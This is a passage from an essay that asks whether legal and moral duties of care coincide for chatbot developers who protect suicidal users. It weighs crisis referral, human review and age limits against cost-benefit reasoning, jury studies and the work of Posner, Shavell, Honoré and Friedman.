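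In these cases, cost had no significant effect when the defendant was a company, which fits Viscusi's finding that jurors tend to punish companies for making cost-benefit calculations. The results suggest that a chatbot developer cannot count on jurors to excuse it for skipping measure 2 (human review and alerts) on the grounds that the measure costs more than it saves. However, the cases were short written ones without lawyers or deliberation, so they are only a rough guide to real trials.

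The verdict might also depend on whether lawyers describe the probability of harm to one person or to anyone at all. Jaeger's cricket cases gave the probability that a ball would hit anyone in a neighbouring park. The equivalent figure for a chatbot is the probability that at least one user will die in a given year because the developer skipped the measure. For Measure 2, that probability is above 99%, even though the measure reduces the average user's yearly risk of death by only one in 20 million.

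Jaeger describes the effect of probability as Kantian, referring to the view that it is wrong to impose a significant risk on people without their consent, even if avoiding it would be expensive. Jurors seem to give this moral reason some weight. The effect of custom is harder to reconcile with morality, because a precaution matters just as much to a user in danger if competitors neglect it. Custom can be evidence of what a precaution costs or achieves, but participants in the first two 2021 experiments already had that information. They may have thought it unfair to single out one company for doing what nearly all the others did, which bears on how much to blame the company.

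The law's use of the word "reasonable" is a fairly good argument that the legal and moral standards draw on some of the same reasons, since jurors rely partly on moral ones. It is a weaker argument that the standards lead to the same verdicts, because jurors may excuse a developer for skipping a precaution it morally should have taken if most of its competitors also skip it.

### Welfare as a shared purpose

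Economists have a different argument that the two standards agree. Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, proposed in 1972 that negligence law broadly encourages people to take precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent. If morality also exists to promote welfare, it should require the same precautions. Both standards would then require measure 1 (retraining and crisis referral) but not measure 2 or measure 3 (ending companion chat for under-18s).

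Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell defend the moral half of this argument in *Moral Rules and the Moral Sentiments* (2001). They argue that a society that wanted to maximise welfare would use guilt and feelings of virtue mainly to influence acts that affect other people, for instance by making people feel guilty about causing harm. On this view, morality and law serve the same purpose.

Some judges have reasoned differently, which casts doubt on the legal half of the argument. In Bolton v Stone (1951), a cricket ball flew out of an English ground and hit a woman in the road. The House of Lords found for the club because the risk had been so small. But Lord Reid wrote that a court should consider the likelihood and seriousness of an injury and ignore the difficulty of preventing it. In his view, a club that could not play without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all. He later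 accepted, in a 1967 case, that the cost of a precaution matters when a risk is real but small. Jaeger also cites the legal historian Gary Schwartz, who studied nineteenth-century opinions in New Hampshire and California and found no case in which financial cost alone excused a defendant for omitting a particular precaution.

Posner's supporters can reply that the theory is about the outcomes of cases, so it can be correct even if judges don't reason like economists. Reid and the Hand formula give the same result if a risk is tiny and the precaution expensive. They differ when a serious risk is expensive to remove, which could happen with measure 2 if it protects a small group in great danger.

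The moral half can also be disputed. In their 2002 book *Fairness versus Welfare*, Kaplow and Shavell argue that any principle of fairness that overrides welfare can make everyone worse off. A principle that required measure 2 could do so if all users ran the same risk, but the measure may be worth $32.50 to each of the 2 million users at acute risk and nothing to the others.

An economist could reply by imagining people who do not know which group they will be in. Each would have a 2% chance of being at acute risk. Measure 2 would be worth 65 cents to them (2% of $32.50), so they would refuse to pay the dollar it costs.

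This is a good reply if people should choose moral principles without knowing their own situation. But someone with a history of depression does know their situation, and contractualists ask which principles that person could reasonably reject. The economist assumes that such knowledge should not count, which is the point in dispute.

The welfare argument is mainly about reasons and derives its verdicts from them. If its moral half fails, law and ethics would no longer have to agree on measure 2. They may still agree on measure 1, because every moral theory considered here requires a precaution that prevents eight deaths for $10 million.

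### The limits of what courts can enforce

Even if law and morality had the same purpose, they might require different conduct, because they influence people in different ways. Shavell (2001), in *Law versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct*, compares them by what they cost to run, how large and how likely their sanctions are, and how much information they need. The comparison suggests an argument that the two standards differ:

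1. The law works mainly through sanctions, and before a court or regulator can impose one, it must find out what happened. This takes time and money.
2. Morality works partly through conscience, which needs no trial because people usually know what they have done.
3. Lawmakers therefore prefer rules that they can enforce. They leave out some moral duties, and they replace some moral distinctions with lines that officials can easily check.
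4. As a result, the law requires less than morality in some places and more in others.

The common law requires less than morality in that it doesn't oblige anyone to rescue a stranger. The law also requires less when it comes to how well a company does what the law prescribes. For example, New York's chatbot law requires a referral to crisis services when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. An inspector can check a transcript for the referral, but it would be much harder to check whether the chatbot handled a user's refusal as well as a thoughtful person would.

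The law can require more than morality does, for example by setting an age limit. Suppose, as before, that 5 million under-18s use companion chat and that all the deaths would occur among 100,000 of them. A ban on under-18s would exclude 49 teenagers who are not at risk for every one who is. If the developer could tell them apart, morality might require it to restrict only the 100,000. A legislature might still choose the ban, because an official can verify someone's age more easily than their state of mind.

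One objection is that difficulty proving a breach affects whether a developer is held liable more than it affects what the law requires. A driver who speeds on an empty road breaks the law even if nobody can prove it. Negligence law likewise requires reasonable care from a developer even if its failures will never be discovered, and "reasonable" is flexible enough to include most of what matters morally.

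This objection is correct about negligence, so the argument succeeds only where lawmakers have adjusted the rule itself to make it enforceable, as when they set an age limit or decline to create a duty to rescue. In those cases the legal and moral verdicts differ, though the reasons behind law and morality might be the same.

The second premise is also weaker for companies than for individuals. An engineer who cancels a safety test and a colleague who notices more complaints from distressed users may not know what the other knows, so neither feels guilty. If conscience works badly inside companies, lawmakers have more reason to impose strict rules on them, even rules that are expensive to enforce.

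The philosopher H. L. A. Hart's work, which people sometimes cite to support the view that law and morality differ, shows only that they can differ. Hart (1958) argued for separating the question of what the law is from the question of what it ought to be, so that a rule can be valid law even if it is morally bad. Green (2008) dismisses as silly the interpretation that Hart wanted law to stay clear of morality, and Gardner notes that Hart discussed several suggested necessary connections between the two. Hart's view would remain true even in a country whose laws matched morality exactly, so we need practical considerations like Shavell's to show where actual laws depart from morality.

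### Law as a way to settle what morality leaves open

Morality may require a precaution without specifying it exactly. A developer that reviews flagged conversations should do so promptly, but no moral theory sets the limit at 30 minutes rather than 60. The philosopher John Finnis, following Thomas Aquinas, calls the lawmaker's choice in such cases *determination*. Aquinas compared it to that of a builder, who starts with the general idea of a house and must decide on a particular shape.

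Tony Honoré, another legal philosopher, argued that much of morality is incomplete without law. For instance, people have a moral duty to contribute to the cost of public services, but they cannot know how much they owe until the law sets a tax. Once a legitimate authority has set the tax at an acceptable level, they have a moral duty to pay it. Similarly, if a fair law required developers to complete each review within 30 minutes, users could rely on that limit and competitors would bear the cost too. A developer that took 60 minutes would then be acting wrongly, although 60 minutes might have been acceptable before.

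This argument is about verdicts, and it counts the law itself among the moral reasons for them. It assumes that morality permits a range of options, which is plausible for a time limit but less plausible for measure 2. A contractualist may think that morality requires the measure, and a consequentialist may think that the money would do more good elsewhere, but neither thinks that morality leaves the choice open.

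Defenders of the argument can reply that people who disagree still have to live under common rules, so if a fair legislature required measure 2, even a developer that considered it wasteful would have good moral reason to comply. The reply does not work when the law only permits a developer to stop after measure 1, because a developer that believes it owes its users more can provide more without breaking any rule. The law can therefore raise what morality requires more easily than it can lower it.

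**Where the law is unsettled.** American courts have not decided whether a chatbot is a product or when a developer must alert someone about a user in danger. On Honoré's view, this leaves part of the developer's moral duty incomplete, but the developer is not free to do nothing. Measure 1 is within any acceptable range, so it remains a duty. For the other measures, the developer has to do some of the lawmaker's work. It could choose a level that it would be willing to see imposed on every company, publish its reasons and change course when a legislature decides otherwise, which would be easier to defend than waiting because the law is uncertain.

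A developer's legal duties can differ between countries even when its moral duties do not. The law might require human review for a suicidal user in one country but not for a suicidal user of the same chatbot in another. If the only difference is that one legislature has acted and the other has not, both users have the same moral claim. Some variation is still legitimate, because police, hospitals and privacy laws differ, and an alert that helps in one country may be dangerous in another.

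A law in one country can also change what negligence law requires elsewhere. Suppose that $40 million of measure 2's yearly cost is fixed and the other $60 million is proportional to the number of users covered. If a country with a fifth of the users requires the measure by statute, the developer must already pay the fixed cost. Extending the measure to the remaining users would then cost $48 million a year and prevent four deaths, valued at $52 million. The Hand formula would now require the extension, although it did not require measure 2 before.

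Legal standards may also differ less between countries than they appear to. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) challenges the common assumption that "reasonableness" has no shared core across languages and legal systems. If the paper is right, courts in different countries may reach different verdicts because they face different facts or value safety differently, even though they understand reasonable care in much the same way.

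### Obeying the law as a company's whole duty

A developer might accept that the law is incomplete and still deny that it owes anything more. The economist Milton Friedman's 1970 essay on the social responsibility of business is the classic source for this position. The argument runs as follows:

1. Managers work for shareholders, who generally want the company to make as much money as possible.
2. A manager who spends more on a social goal than the law requires, without benefiting the company, is spending other people's money.
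3. Elected governments should decide how much a society gives up for such goals, because voters can hold them to account.
4. A company that increases its profits within the rules of the game has therefore done all that it owes.

On this argument, the legal and ethical standards for a company always agree, because obeying the law satisfies both. Friedman applied the reasoning to pollution, so it would presumably also apply to measure 2 if the law did not require that measure. But Friedman also expected companies to follow society's ethical customs and to avoid deception and fraud, so the claim that a company need only obey the law is stronger than what he wrote.

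It also differs from mere fear of punishment. *Norms in Law and Economics* (2005) quotes the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's description of a man who cares nothing for ethical rules but wants to avoid paying money and going to jail. Such a man would break the law whenever doing so was profitable, but Friedman's company would still obey it, and so would take measure 1 even if the damages for skipping the measure were lower than the cost of taking it.

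The third premise is weakest when the developer knows more than the government. Suppose a legislature decides not to require human review because it believes that the measure would prevent one death a year for $100 million. The developer's data show that it would prevent ten, valued at $130 million. The legislature's reasoning would then support the requirement. The developer cannot claim that elected representatives have weighed the cost against the lives at stake, because they underestimated how many deaths the measure would prevent.

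Lobbying makes the problem worse, because a company that persuades legislators to drop a rule cannot then treat the rule's absence as an independent judgement that its conduct is acceptable. Lobbying is not always wrong, since companies often understand better than legislators how a rule would work. But a developer that argues against human review while withholding the figure of ten deaths undermines the process Friedman's argument relies on.

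A defender of the argument could add a duty of candour, under which the company would have to tell lawmakers what it knows and then follow whatever rules they make. This improves the argument, and it requires more than avoiding fraud, because silence often doesn't legally count as fraud. But it doesn't address the harm that occurs before the government acts. If a statute requiring measure 2 took three years to pass, and the developer waited for it, 15 people would die whom the measure would have saved.

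The first two premises are also weaker than they seem. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that managers should serve shareholders' welfare, which is broader than their financial return. Shareholders who care about a cause can often donate their dividends to it, but no donation can bring back a user who has died, so many might prefer the company to prevent the death. And a company that makes its own product less dangerous is not giving to charity. Most people think individuals must avoid harming others even where no law requires it, and it is unclear why acting through a company should free them from this duty.

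Finally, a chatbot developer who wants to do only what the law requires still has to think about what users can fairly expect. To comply with negligence law, the developer has to predict what a jury would consider reasonable, and if jurors reason like Jaeger's participants, they will not decide on cost alone.
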